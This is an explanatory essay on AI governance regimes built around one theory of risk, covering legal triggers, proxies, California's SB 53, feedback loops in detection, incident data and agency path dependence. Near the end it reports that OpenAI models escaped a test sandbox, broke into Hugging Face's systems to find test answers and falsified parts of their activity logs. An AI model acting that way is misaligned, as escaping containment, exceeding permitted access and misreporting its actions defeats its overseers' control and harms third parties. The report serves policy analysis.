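# Governance Regimes Built Around a Single Theory of AI Risk

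## What it means to found a regime on one theory of AI risk

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, specialist agencies, export controls and treaty negotiations. Most of these arrangements began with a theory of how AI would hurt people. For example, legislators who feared very large models or biased hiring software wrote rules for those systems. This is a normal and often good way to make law, but it causes problems if the harm comes from elsewhere while the legal duties, budget and experts remain assigned to the original risk.

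### The basic terms

A *regime* is the set of rules, bodies and procedures through which a government or group of states handles one problem. The term comes from the study of international relations, where Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982) defined regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Krasner's principles include beliefs about cause and effect, so a regime by this definition already includes a theory of the danger. *The Government of Risk* (2001) gives a more practical description for regulation inside one country, comparing nine British regimes for dangers as different as radon gas, dangerous dogs and pesticide residues. In the book's account, as summarised in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019), a regime gathers information, sets standards and changes behaviour.

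A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes harm, by what route and to whom. AI has many of them. *Astra* (2026), a paper on assessing AI safety risks, reports that MIT's AI Risk Repository merges 65 earlier taxonomies into a database of 1,612 risks. Researchers condense such lists in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts by cause: misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with an AI system; misalignment, where the system pursues goals that differ from what people intended; and systemic risk, where harm emerges from complex interactions among systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts by impact into five groups. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) objects that the common division into misuse and accidents neglects structural risks, which come from the social and political conditions around the technology. A lawmaker who starts from that division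 will have no category for structural risks.

A *founding theory* is the threat model that lawmakers design a regime to address and take for granted in its rules. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the research field, explains that the theory matters because people who disagree about how AI will develop and who will deploy it tend to disagree about which interventions are worth having. Statutes don't always state their founding theory, and the quickest way to find it is usually to look at the *trigger*, the legal condition that brings a system, firm or act under the regime's duties.

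Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare three triggers for regulating the most advanced AI. Lawmakers can attach duties to a property of the model, to how it is used, or to the company that develops it. A model trigger makes sense if the danger sits in the model, a use trigger if legislators can foresee which uses will do harm, and a company trigger if the danger depends on how the company trains, guards and deploys all its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the company trigger because large developers change more slowly than their models do. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They also warn that rules on use write present assumptions about how the world should work into law. The same seems true of the other two triggers.

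Many triggers rely on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a danger that nobody can measure directly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why rules for new technologies fail, borrows the example of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Some people drive safely above 55 and others dangerously below it, but a number is far easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely". The article also uses an old example from legal philosophy, a sign that bans vehicles from a park. If the purpose was to spare visitors diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the purpose was to stop loud music, the ban is underinclusive, because people can still carry in speakers. So nobody can judge a proxy without knowing which danger it stands for. A proxy can also come to fit its purpose less well while its wording stays the same, as when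 electric wheelchairs and drones arrive after the sign went up.

### Four theories of the danger

One theory holds that danger grows with the scale of training. More computing power produces more capable models, and past some point those capabilities could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. The model might also be misaligned. The extreme case is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This theory naturally leads to a compute threshold, a rule that puts duties on developers before release if they train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, name New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as laws that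 treat compute as a proxy for risk.

Under the misuse theory, the danger is that a criminal, a terrorist or a state will use AI for fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even if the AI works exactly as its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A regime built on this theory would naturally try to keep dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them, through security testing, safeguards, limits on access and export controls. In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier asks the US Congress for supervised access to biological design tools and compulsory testing of autonomous systems.

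Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful or unjustified disadvantage to a protected group caused by an automated decision. The harm falls on individual applicants for a job, a loan or an insurance policy, who may never learn why they lost out. It happens when an organisation relies on a system that reproduces a bias. A simple scoring program can reproduce a bias as well as a huge model can, so the natural rule governs how a system is used, whatever its size. For example, Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities. Colorado had already enacted a law that addressed the same basic problem.

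The theory behind the autonomous weapons talks concerns machines that select and attack targets without a human decision. The feared harms are wrongful killings for which no one is accountable, and wars that start or spread too fast for anyone to stop. Frazier also worries that small armed groups could use these weapons against much stronger powers. The natural rule is a treaty that bans the weapons or requires human control over each attack. Because this rule applies when no human makes the decision, it leaves open how to treat software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it.

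These four do not cover everything. Bengio and colleagues also treat job losses and the erosion of human autonomy as serious risks. Even a body that makes no rules has to choose what to look at, and their 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition addressed, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They narrowed the scope for a sensible reason, to complement other assessments such as the United Nations' scientific panel.

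There is a respectable case for choosing narrowly. Frazier argues that regulators should spend nearly all their attention on threats that AI makes newly possible, because existing law, with modest changes, can handle familiar ones such as discrimination and deceptive media. Broad rules burden small firms more than large ones, and security can win votes from both American parties. The argument's weak spot is sorting new threats from familiar ones. Frazier concedes that privacy could fit either category, because AI can infer depression from a person's language or pregnancy from purchases, which produces personal data that nobody agreed to hand over. Whether that is a new threat or an old one made worse is a matter of judgement, and a regime founded on the distinction would have to settle it at the start.

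### The argument against relying on one theory

The argument that single-theory regimes misdirect protection has four steps, and it needs all of them.

When a regime is founded, nobody knows which danger from AI will dominate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. Harms from AI-generated media are well documented, but much of the case about future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Charlotte Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that founders build institutions around the promise and peril they see at the time, and that this would matter much less if experts could forecast AI's path and agreed about it. The founders are guessing, even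 if their guess turns out to be right.

Next, officials build the guess into the regime's rules, data collection and staffing. The statute sets a trigger, and the agency collects reports on whatever the trigger covers. It hires people who understand that danger, perhaps civil rights lawyers or engineers who can test models. Each of these decisions is reasonable.

These choices then reinforce themselves through what political scientists call *path dependence*, in which early choices make alternatives increasingly hard to adopt. The last stage is *lock-in*, where a body keeps its course even when better options are available. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in less to the merits of the chosen option than to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines and sometimes small accidents. In regulation, this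 might mean that firms have paid for one kind of audit, inspectors know one kind of test, and neighbouring governments have copied the definitions. These mechanisms would lock in a correct theory as firmly as a false one, so a regime's persistence does not show whether its founding theory is correct.

Finally, contrary evidence is either not collected or not used, and protection goes to the wrong place. These failures need different remedies. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses the phrase "governance lock-in" for regulators' narrow focus on the technology's direct environmental impacts, which overlooks the indirect ones. A badly chosen trigger for legal duties can even reduce the evidence available. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if these duties began only when a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for such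 properties.

The step about self-reinforcement is the most doubtful for AI. The mechanisms are plausible, but governments and legislatures rewrote or dropped several early AI regimes within about two years, which would be unlikely if those regimes had been locked in.

### Other reasons why a regime might stay the same

A regulator who watches for the same danger for twenty years may be working from the right theory. This is hard to establish from results, because the harm may be absent either because the rule prevented it or because it was never going to happen.

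Powerful parties may block change. *The Government of Risk* counts organised interests among the things that shape a regime, alongside the type of risk and public attitudes to it. Frazier notes that large technology companies can afford compliance departments and smaller competitors often cannot, which would give an established firm some reason to defend a rule it has already paid to meet. In that case, officials may know where the harm is but lose the fight over what to do about it.

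A regime can also fail to respond to a danger because nobody has the authority to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had set up an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, and that no named institute held enforcement powers. Such an institute could gather excellent evidence of a neglected danger and be unable to do more than publish it. The study also makes it harder to say when a regime was founded, because four in five of the institutions that govern general-purpose AI in these jurisdictions are older than their AI mandate, and only nine of 144 governance bodies are dedicated AI regulators. Many of these institutions therefore brought a theory of harm from another field, such as privacy or product safety.

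### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to tell these explanations apart:

1. Was there evidence that the danger lay elsewhere?
2. Did that evidence reach the responsible body?
3. Could the body act on it?
4. Did it act, and what made it do so?

The evidence has to date from the time of the choice, or the judgment relies on hindsight. Some of it also has to come from outside the regime, from courts, journalists, academics or victims, because a regulator that collects data on only one danger will always appear to have chosen correctly.

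If no evidence against the founding theory existed, the theory may well have been right, or at least nobody had grounds to drop it. If evidence existed but never reached officials, that suggests a problem with *intake*, the reports, audits, tests and complaints through which they learn about harm. This result best fits the argument against single theories. If the evidence reached a body with no power to change the rules, that lack of authority is enough to explain why the rules stayed the same. The hardest case to interpret is one where officials had both the evidence and the power to act but did nothing. Attachment to the original mission or pressure from industry or ministers would each produce that result, and only a record of who opposed the change can distinguish them.

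A regime can change its rules without changing its founding theory. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied how British risk regulators responded to demands for more openness. They distinguished first-order changes, which rearrange procedures but leave an organisation's core values alone, from second-order changes, which alter those values. A similar distinction applies to founding theories. An agency that raises a compute threshold still believes that training scale tracks danger, while one that gives up the threshold because small models keep causing harm has changed its theory. The reason for a change also matters. If a legislature repeals a law because businesses found it expensive, the founding theory is gone, but nobody has learned anything new about where the harm is.

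## How a theory of danger shapes what a regime measures and learns

Whether evidence of a neglected danger reaches a regime's officials depends on ordinary drafting, hiring and budget decisions. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a useful example because its supporters wanted it to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, the state checks their claims, and later laws draw on the results. They also expect California's early design choices, including how officials sort incident reports, to shape its handling of AI risk for years.

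### From the theory to the institution

Lawmakers begin by defining the harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide in each of sixty towns, the deaths would fall outside the definition because they did not happen in a single incident. Officials would open no file on them, even though no one had decided to ignore them.

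SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that California might then need more legislation. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that people can adapt one general-purpose model to many uses, so rules aimed at the model may miss risks that arise from particular uses. Officials will find it hard to notice either gap from their own records, since companies the law doesn't cover have no duty to send them anything.

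The reporting duty further limits what the regime learns. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed, so most near misses need not be reported, although they may be the best early warning of a catastrophe. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials are not required to review those reports, as they are with developers' reports.

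California gave the job of reading the reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which makes sense if the danger is a sudden disaster. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI changes the kinds of expertise that oversight needs. An office that hired for disasters may have few people who would recognise a slow harm. Its staff would probably not notice this gap, because the reports they receive are about disasters.

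An expert interviewed by CalMatters (2025) thought SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. Agencies often justify their budgets by citing their caseloads, which they cannot do for a danger that produces no recorded cases.

The last step is the measure of success. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the number is low, the models may be safe, the definition may be too strict or the companies may not be reporting. (Officials who enforce bias audits of hiring software have a similar problem, because the number of completed audits doesn't tell them how many applicants lost out unfairly.)

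SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to conduct a yearly review, but the review is required to consider only three definitions, all about which models and developers the law covers. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the review as guidance on "the scope of entities subject to the bill". Nobody has a standing duty to ask whether the law defines harm correctly. Legislators can still ask, but the law contains no falsification trigger, meaning a finding specified in advance that would oblige them to.

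### When a proxy stops tracking the danger

*Governance misspecification* happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI safety research, where a system is misspecified if its behaviour departs from what its designers wanted. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of an AI agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would score by finishing the race. Instead it circled endlessly, hitting the same bonus targets and crashing into other boats. In law, the rule's purpose corresponds to what the designers wanted, its text to the reward, and the effects of enforcing it to the boat's behaviour.

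The article's clearest example of a wrong guess about technology is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The US Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, so it wrote detailed rules for them and excluded recordings stored on computer drives. MP3 players made the law obsolete within six years, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied music from a computer.

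Export controls on powerful computers failed differently, because their purpose, to stop hostile states from using the machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons, remained sensible. The US government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, setting the line at 195 million operations per second in 1991. Officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, finally to 85,000 million. But by the late 1990s engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines no longer made much sense at any level. The government kept this type of limit until 2006.

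The regulator was attentive in a way, revising the number six times in about six years. But each revision settled only how high the number should be, not the more important question of whether it still measured the danger. An agency can therefore update its proxy often and still misdirect its effort without feeling complacent. These cases show how misspecification happens, but not how common it is, because the article selected them as examples of failure.

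### A worked example with two kinds of harm

To illustrate the effect on learning, suppose a regulator was set up to deal with type A incidents, which happen 10 times a year, while type B incidents happen 40 times. The share of each type that its inspectors detect equals the share of their time they spend on it, so if they spend 80% of their time on A, they find 80% of the A incidents.

At the start, they spend 80% of their effort on danger A and 20% on danger B, and they record 8 incidents of each. If the split never changes, they will record 8 of each every year, and the director will reasonably believe that the two dangers are equally common, even though B is four times as common.

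Now suppose the director sets each year's effort according to the previous year's recorded counts:

| Year | Effort on A / B (%) | A recorded, of 10 | B recorded, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 / 80 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 / 94 | 0.6 | 37.6 |

By year 3 the effort matches the true frequencies, but the director keeps shifting it to follow the counts. B now produces more records both because it is more common and because more inspectors are looking for it, so following the counts gives B's higher frequency double weight. The ratio of B effort to A effort quadruples every year, and by year 4 the regulator has almost abandoned A.

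The director can correct for this by dividing the recorded cases by the detection rate. In year 1 this gives the true numbers, 8 / 0.8 = 10 for A and 8 / 0.2 = 40 for B. The director could move straight to a 20/80 split and stay there, since the following year's records would again give 2 / 0.2 = 10 and 32 / 0.8 = 40.

This depends on knowing the detection rate, and effort is only a rough guide to it. If B were twice as hard to find, inspectors who spent 20% of their time on it would detect 10% of the cases, or 4. Dividing 4 by 0.2 would give 20, half the true number.

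The correction fails if B has no reporting channel, perhaps because the victims don't know that software made the decision. The regulator then records 8 for A and 0 for B, and dividing B's count by its detection rate gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. The regulator records the same counts the next year if the split of effort is fixed, and the director moves all effort to A if it follows the counts. Adding B to the agency's legal mandate doesn't help unless somebody also creates a way to find out about it.

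So the narrow starting point does less damage here than the fixed allocation and the missing channel. A regulator that began with its attention badly skewed towards A could correct itself after one year of records, provided that it looked at B a little and was free to move its inspectors. But a regime so narrow that it spends nothing on B has no intake for B either, so narrowness and missing intake become the same problem. The example also assumes that every incident is equally bad. If one A incident could kill thousands of people, it might be right to spend most of the effort on A, though the director would still need to know about the 40.

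### The same problem in predictive policing

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a related result about software that decides where to send police officers. They modelled the software as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day someone draws a ball, and an officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the neighbourhood the officer did not visit add no balls.

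If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the software's allocation of visits does not come to reflect this. The share of visits to each neighbourhood settles at a random value, with probabilities that depend only on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the software eventually sends the officer to the second neighbourhood almost every time.

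Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use there implied that if patrols were split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the top area should get 56.7%, but the simulation converged on 100%. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The regulator in the worked example would have the same problem. If victims reported every incident and officials simply added those reports to what inspectors found, the split would settle at about 13/87 instead of 20/80.

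Their remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If officers go to one area 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. On average this has the same effect as dividing by the detection rate, and it brought the simulated patrols close to the true proportions. But the proof generously assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate wherever they are. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might then stop working. They also did not model different types of crime with different chances of discovery, which is the situation an AI regulator faces.

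Policing software can also redirect patrols every day, whereas statutes and specialist staff keep a regulator's effort in place for years. An AI regulator therefore seems more likely to get stuck at 8 and 8 than to keep shifting effort towards one danger. The result for equal crime rates is probably more relevant, because in that case the initial belief shapes the outcome and nobody collects the data that would correct it.

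### What AI incident records can show in 2026

Public databases are the obvious source of evidence from outside a regime. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions, and 9,218 in the monitor that the OECD compiles from news articles. A harm enters a database only if it is detectable, somebody recognises AI's part in it, a record survives, someone reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. Even if 80% of cases got through each of these six stages, only about 26% would be included.

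Incident data also miss some harms more than others. News stories favour sudden, dramatic events, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, notes a tilt towards large, English-speaking firms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account, and warns that dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) finds a similar weakness for technical incidents in which nobody dies, and adds that a report can take months to enter a database.

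A rising incident count is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, it mixes how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. Using company figures and surveys, they estimated that the number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But they estimated that conversations seeking such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%.

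This is a realistic example of the detection-rate correction, and it shows how heavily the correction relies on assumptions. The estimate extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues rate their own confidence as medium. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their failures.

Companies hold much better information than journalists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of instructions to human raters that bias a model's training, which news reports are unlikely to uncover. Compulsory reporting could bring such details to regulators, but Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties as narrow. Those in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Reports go to different authorities, and no one has a mandate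 to combine or publish them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and New York's similar reporting duty begins only in 2027.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to find the answers to a hacking test. An autonomous cyberattack by a model that has evaded its developer's control is very close to the danger that California's SB 53 was meant to address. Yet at a hearing in August a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

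SB 53's reporting rule counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer can count without either, but not if the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this exemption covered OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill rather than trying to elicit deception, and agents in the incident also falsified parts of their activity logs. Whether or not the exemption applied, the reporting rule missed a danger that the law's founding theory had anticipated.

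The state learned of the incident because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI chose to disclose its part. It then reacted fairly quickly. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that included wider incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. These proposals would fix how California learns about the danger it already feared. They would do much less for harms like the sixty separate suicides, which the law's definition of catastrophe would still leave out.

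## What research says about agencies that keep their founding mission

California's definition of catastrophe could survive for years because changing it keeps getting harder, or because officials prefer the work they know. Researchers have studied both explanations mostly in companies and the US federal government, and their findings only partly support the common belief that agencies never change.

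### How an organisation becomes path dependent

*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) defines path dependence more strictly than the broad idea that history matters. It describes a path as a rigid and possibly inefficient pattern of action that forms in three phases, through positive feedback and the unintended effects of earlier decisions.

During *preformation* the organisation has many options, although its existing rules and culture already favour some of them. Then a decision, perhaps a small one, happens to start a self-reinforcing pattern. In the *formation* phase, each repetition of the pattern makes the next one more attractive. People can still choose differently, but doing so gets harder. By the *lock-in* phase, even newcomers have to adopt the pattern.

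The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which has dominated for more than a century although engineers have designed layouts said to be faster. Lock-in is looser inside an organisation, where managers can give orders and staff interpret the same rule differently. Sydow and colleagues compare it to a corridor within which people can vary how they carry out a pattern. The US officials who kept revising their speed limit for single supercomputers seem to have stayed within such a corridor, but this does not show that self-reinforcement kept them there.

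Four mechanisms drive the formation phase. Sydow and colleagues took most of their examples from companies such as Polaroid, but regulators offer plausible parallels.

*Coordination effects* occur when a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. Bank supervisors in many countries adopted the Basel capital ratios after 1988, which made it easier to compare banks across borders. A supervisor who preferred another measure of risk would have had to give up that advantage or persuade the others to switch.

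*Complementarity effects* occur when practices are worth more together than apart. A medicines regulator that requires controlled trials hires statisticians to read the results, and drug companies build departments to run the trials. If the regulator stopped requiring trials, much of the value of those statisticians and departments would be lost.

*Learning effects* occur because people get faster and more accurate with practice. A new method therefore looks worse at first, even if it would eventually work better. Export-control officials who had spent years rating individual computers would have had to start almost from scratch with clusters.

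*Adaptive expectation effects* occur when people adopt what they expect others to adopt. A government may model its privacy law on the European Union's partly because it expects the European rules to become the norm, and each government that does so makes that expectation more reasonable.

The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. If learning effects hold the old method in place, the new one may need extra money until staff catch up. If coordination effects do, people mainly need to be confident that everyone else will switch too. Sydow and colleagues acknowledge that people who have truly lost the power to choose cannot choose to leave the path. The push therefore has to come from outside the pattern, or from staff who manage to step back and examine it.

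### Inertia and imprinting

Many organisations persist without being path dependent. According to the theory of structural inertia, associated with the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, stable routines make an organisation reliable and accountable, and outsiders reward it for that. Almost every organisation becomes somewhat inert as it grows and ages, even without an escalating feedback process.

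The idea of *imprinting* goes back to Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations take on features of the period in which they are founded and then keep them. Sydow and colleagues distinguish imprinting, where the lasting pattern is present from the start, from path dependence, where the pattern cannot be predicted at the start.

It is hard to explain a founding theory of AI risk by path dependence alone. California's legislators wrote their definition of catastrophe into SB 53 at the start, which looks more like imprinting. Path dependence might explain why the definition would be harder to change in 2035 than in 2026, if by then companies had built reporting systems around it and other states had copied it.

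Two further explanations, *escalating commitment* and sunk costs, are easy to mistake for path dependence. Under escalating commitment, decision-makers put more money into a failing project because they don't want to admit a mistake, whereas path dependence normally includes a long period in which the pattern works well. If sunk costs alone were enough to create path dependence, every investment would do so.

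To show path dependence, Sydow and colleagues ask for evidence that a better alternative existed and that the organisation could not take it up. The researcher must then identify the feedback that caused the rigidity and trace it back to where it began. Finding an old agency that still does its old job is not enough. No AI regime is old enough to provide much of the required evidence.

### Objections to the theory

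The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that harmful lock-in is rare, because if a better alternative were worth the cost of switching, somebody could usually profit by organising the switch. They also disputed the evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their argument is weaker for public agencies, which seldom face competitors. Paul Pierson, whose work Sydow and colleagues draw on, thinks political institutions are especially prone to self-reinforcement, because their goals are complex, it is hard to tell whether their actions work, and the forces that correct their mistakes are weaker.

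In 2010, Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand argued for a narrower definition of path dependence. They would use the term only when chance events select one of several possible outcomes and self-reinforcement then leads to a lock-in that only an outside shock can break. They doubted that historical case studies can test for this, since nobody can rerun history to see whether a different accident would have led to a different outcome, and they recommended simulations and experiments. Sydow and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a deliberate strategy can start a path. Historical case studies remain the most common method in research that uses their framework. Under Vergne and Durand's definition, a threat model that legislators chose deliberately would probably not count as the start of a path.

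Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) answered several other criticisms in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*. Some critics had said the theory leaves out human choice. Sydow and colleagues replied that people make choices in every phase and that even a locked-in pattern would fade if they stopped reproducing it. Others had accused them of treating history as a brute fact. They answered that lock-in is a social creation, but that the people in it can't escape merely by thinking about it differently. Others had called the model linear, as though a given event reliably produced a given result. Sydow and colleagues responded that the same event may or may not set off a feedback process, and that nobody can predict whether it will.

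They also made two points that limit how far the theory can be applied to regulators. Path dependence is "more the exception than the rule", so anyone who claims to have found it has to prove it. A path also usually brings real benefits until circumstances change, when the same habits become a handicap. An AI regime could therefore begin with a sound theory of the danger and go wrong only because the technology changed.

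The theory is still hard to test. If a path can start with a large event or a small one, and lock-in leaves room for variation, then a supporter can describe almost any slow-changing agency as path dependent. If a regime changes quickly, the supporter can say that it had not yet reached lock-in. The fact that some governments rewrote their AI rules within two years is therefore little evidence for or against path dependence, though it does show that those particular rules were still easy to change.

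### Why agencies avoid unfamiliar tasks

Scholars of public administration put more weight on what officials want. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that a government bureau becomes safer as it ages because it gathers clients and allies who will defend it. He also thought older bureaus were less flexible. But to survive, he argued, a bureau had to keep showing influential groups that its services were worthwhile and find new functions before the old ones lost their value.

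James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) explains agencies' attachment to their missions through the behavior of their staff and executives. When staff agree on their central task, they need less supervision and work hard even on things that are hard to measure. But tasks outside the mission get less energy and fewer good people. Wilson also thought that executives often care more about autonomy than about size, so they turn down work that is unlike their core task or likely to make enemies. For example, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover kept the bureau out of drug enforcement for decades.

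Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) emphasises the role of reputation at the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency gained enormous public standing in the early 1960s after it kept thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects elsewhere, off the American market. An official who approves a dangerous drug damages this standing publicly, while patients harmed by a delay to a good drug may never know it. Reputation therefore gives officials a reason to guard the task they are famous for. It can also encourage them to take on a new task if the public already trusts them with something similar.

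These accounts imply different behavior at an AI regulator that tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. On Wilson's account, its scientists would probably treat complaints about biased hiring software as a distraction. Carpenter's argument suggests that they might take on the complaints if their audience expected it, but would worry about handling them badly in public.

### The FBI and terrorism

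The FBI is a good test of whether agencies keep their founding mission because it faced strong outside pressure to change and the outcome is documented. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007) examines why American intelligence agencies adapted so slowly to terrorism after the Cold War. The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but on September 11, 2001, only 6% of its staff were working on counterterrorism, and new agents still got more time for holidays than for counterterrorism training.

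Evidence of the danger existed. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The agencies and their political overseers fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. Some of the evidence also failed to reach the people who needed it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be training terrorists at American flight schools, but the warning reached neither the top of the FBI nor any other intelligence agency. This was partly a failure of intake, made worse by FBI computer systems so limited that agents could not search their case files for the words "flight training school".

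Zegart blames a culture that resisted new tasks, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure that kept agencies apart. Her study has a selection problem, because she chose the case after a disaster, and researchers are less likely to study warnings that an agency sensibly ignored. But the 340 recommendations came before the attacks, so the judgment that the FBI was neglecting terrorism doesn't rest only on hindsight.

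After the September 11 attacks, politicians wanted the FBI to become primarily a counterterrorism agency. Roberts (2009), in *How Security Agencies Control Change*, argues that the FBI resisted changing as much as they asked because of its long-term responsibilities. The number of staff classed as "intelligence" employees rose only from 1,013 in the 2001 fiscal year to 1,164 in early 2004, and the number of language specialists from 390 to 411. Roberts explains this resistance more favourably to the FBI than Zegart does, on the grounds that the country would still need someone to investigate fraud and organised crime, and an agency that gave up that work might not be able to rebuild it.

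The FBI did change a great deal over the following decade. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Terrorism Investigations* (2014) reports that the bureau had about 1,100 intelligence analysts in October 2001 and more than 3,000 by September 2011. Most of that growth seems to have come after 2004, although the two sets of figures may not count quite the same jobs. The number of joint terrorism task forces, which combine federal, state and local investigators, rose from 26 in 1999 to over 100 in 2014.

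In 2011 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, estimated for Congress that the bureau had 10,000 agents in the field before the September 11 attacks, with 30% on national security and the rest on crime. It had since gained 4,000 agents and split the whole force evenly between the two. By his figures, the number of national security agents rose from 3,000 to 7,000, while the number working on crime stayed at 7,000. Congress had paid for a second mission without shrinking the original one.

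In an official review, *The FBI*, Hoffman, Meese and Roemer (2015) found real progress, which they thought had helped to prevent another catastrophic attack, but the FBI's intelligence programmes still lagged behind its law enforcement. Analysts spent their time supporting individual cases at the expense of strategic analysis, which is roughly what one would expect if investigators had absorbed the new staff into the old mission. The commissioners also found causes unrelated to culture, most of them not the FBI's fault. These included budget cuts, conflicting advice from two earlier commissions, and a one-year budget cycle that did not match the five-year cycle of the main intelligence agencies.

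### Whether agencies that adapt live longer

If keeping an old mission threatened an agency's survival, one might expect agencies that did so to disappear. Two studies of American agencies are relevant here, though both are more useful for understanding officials' incentives than for judging their work.

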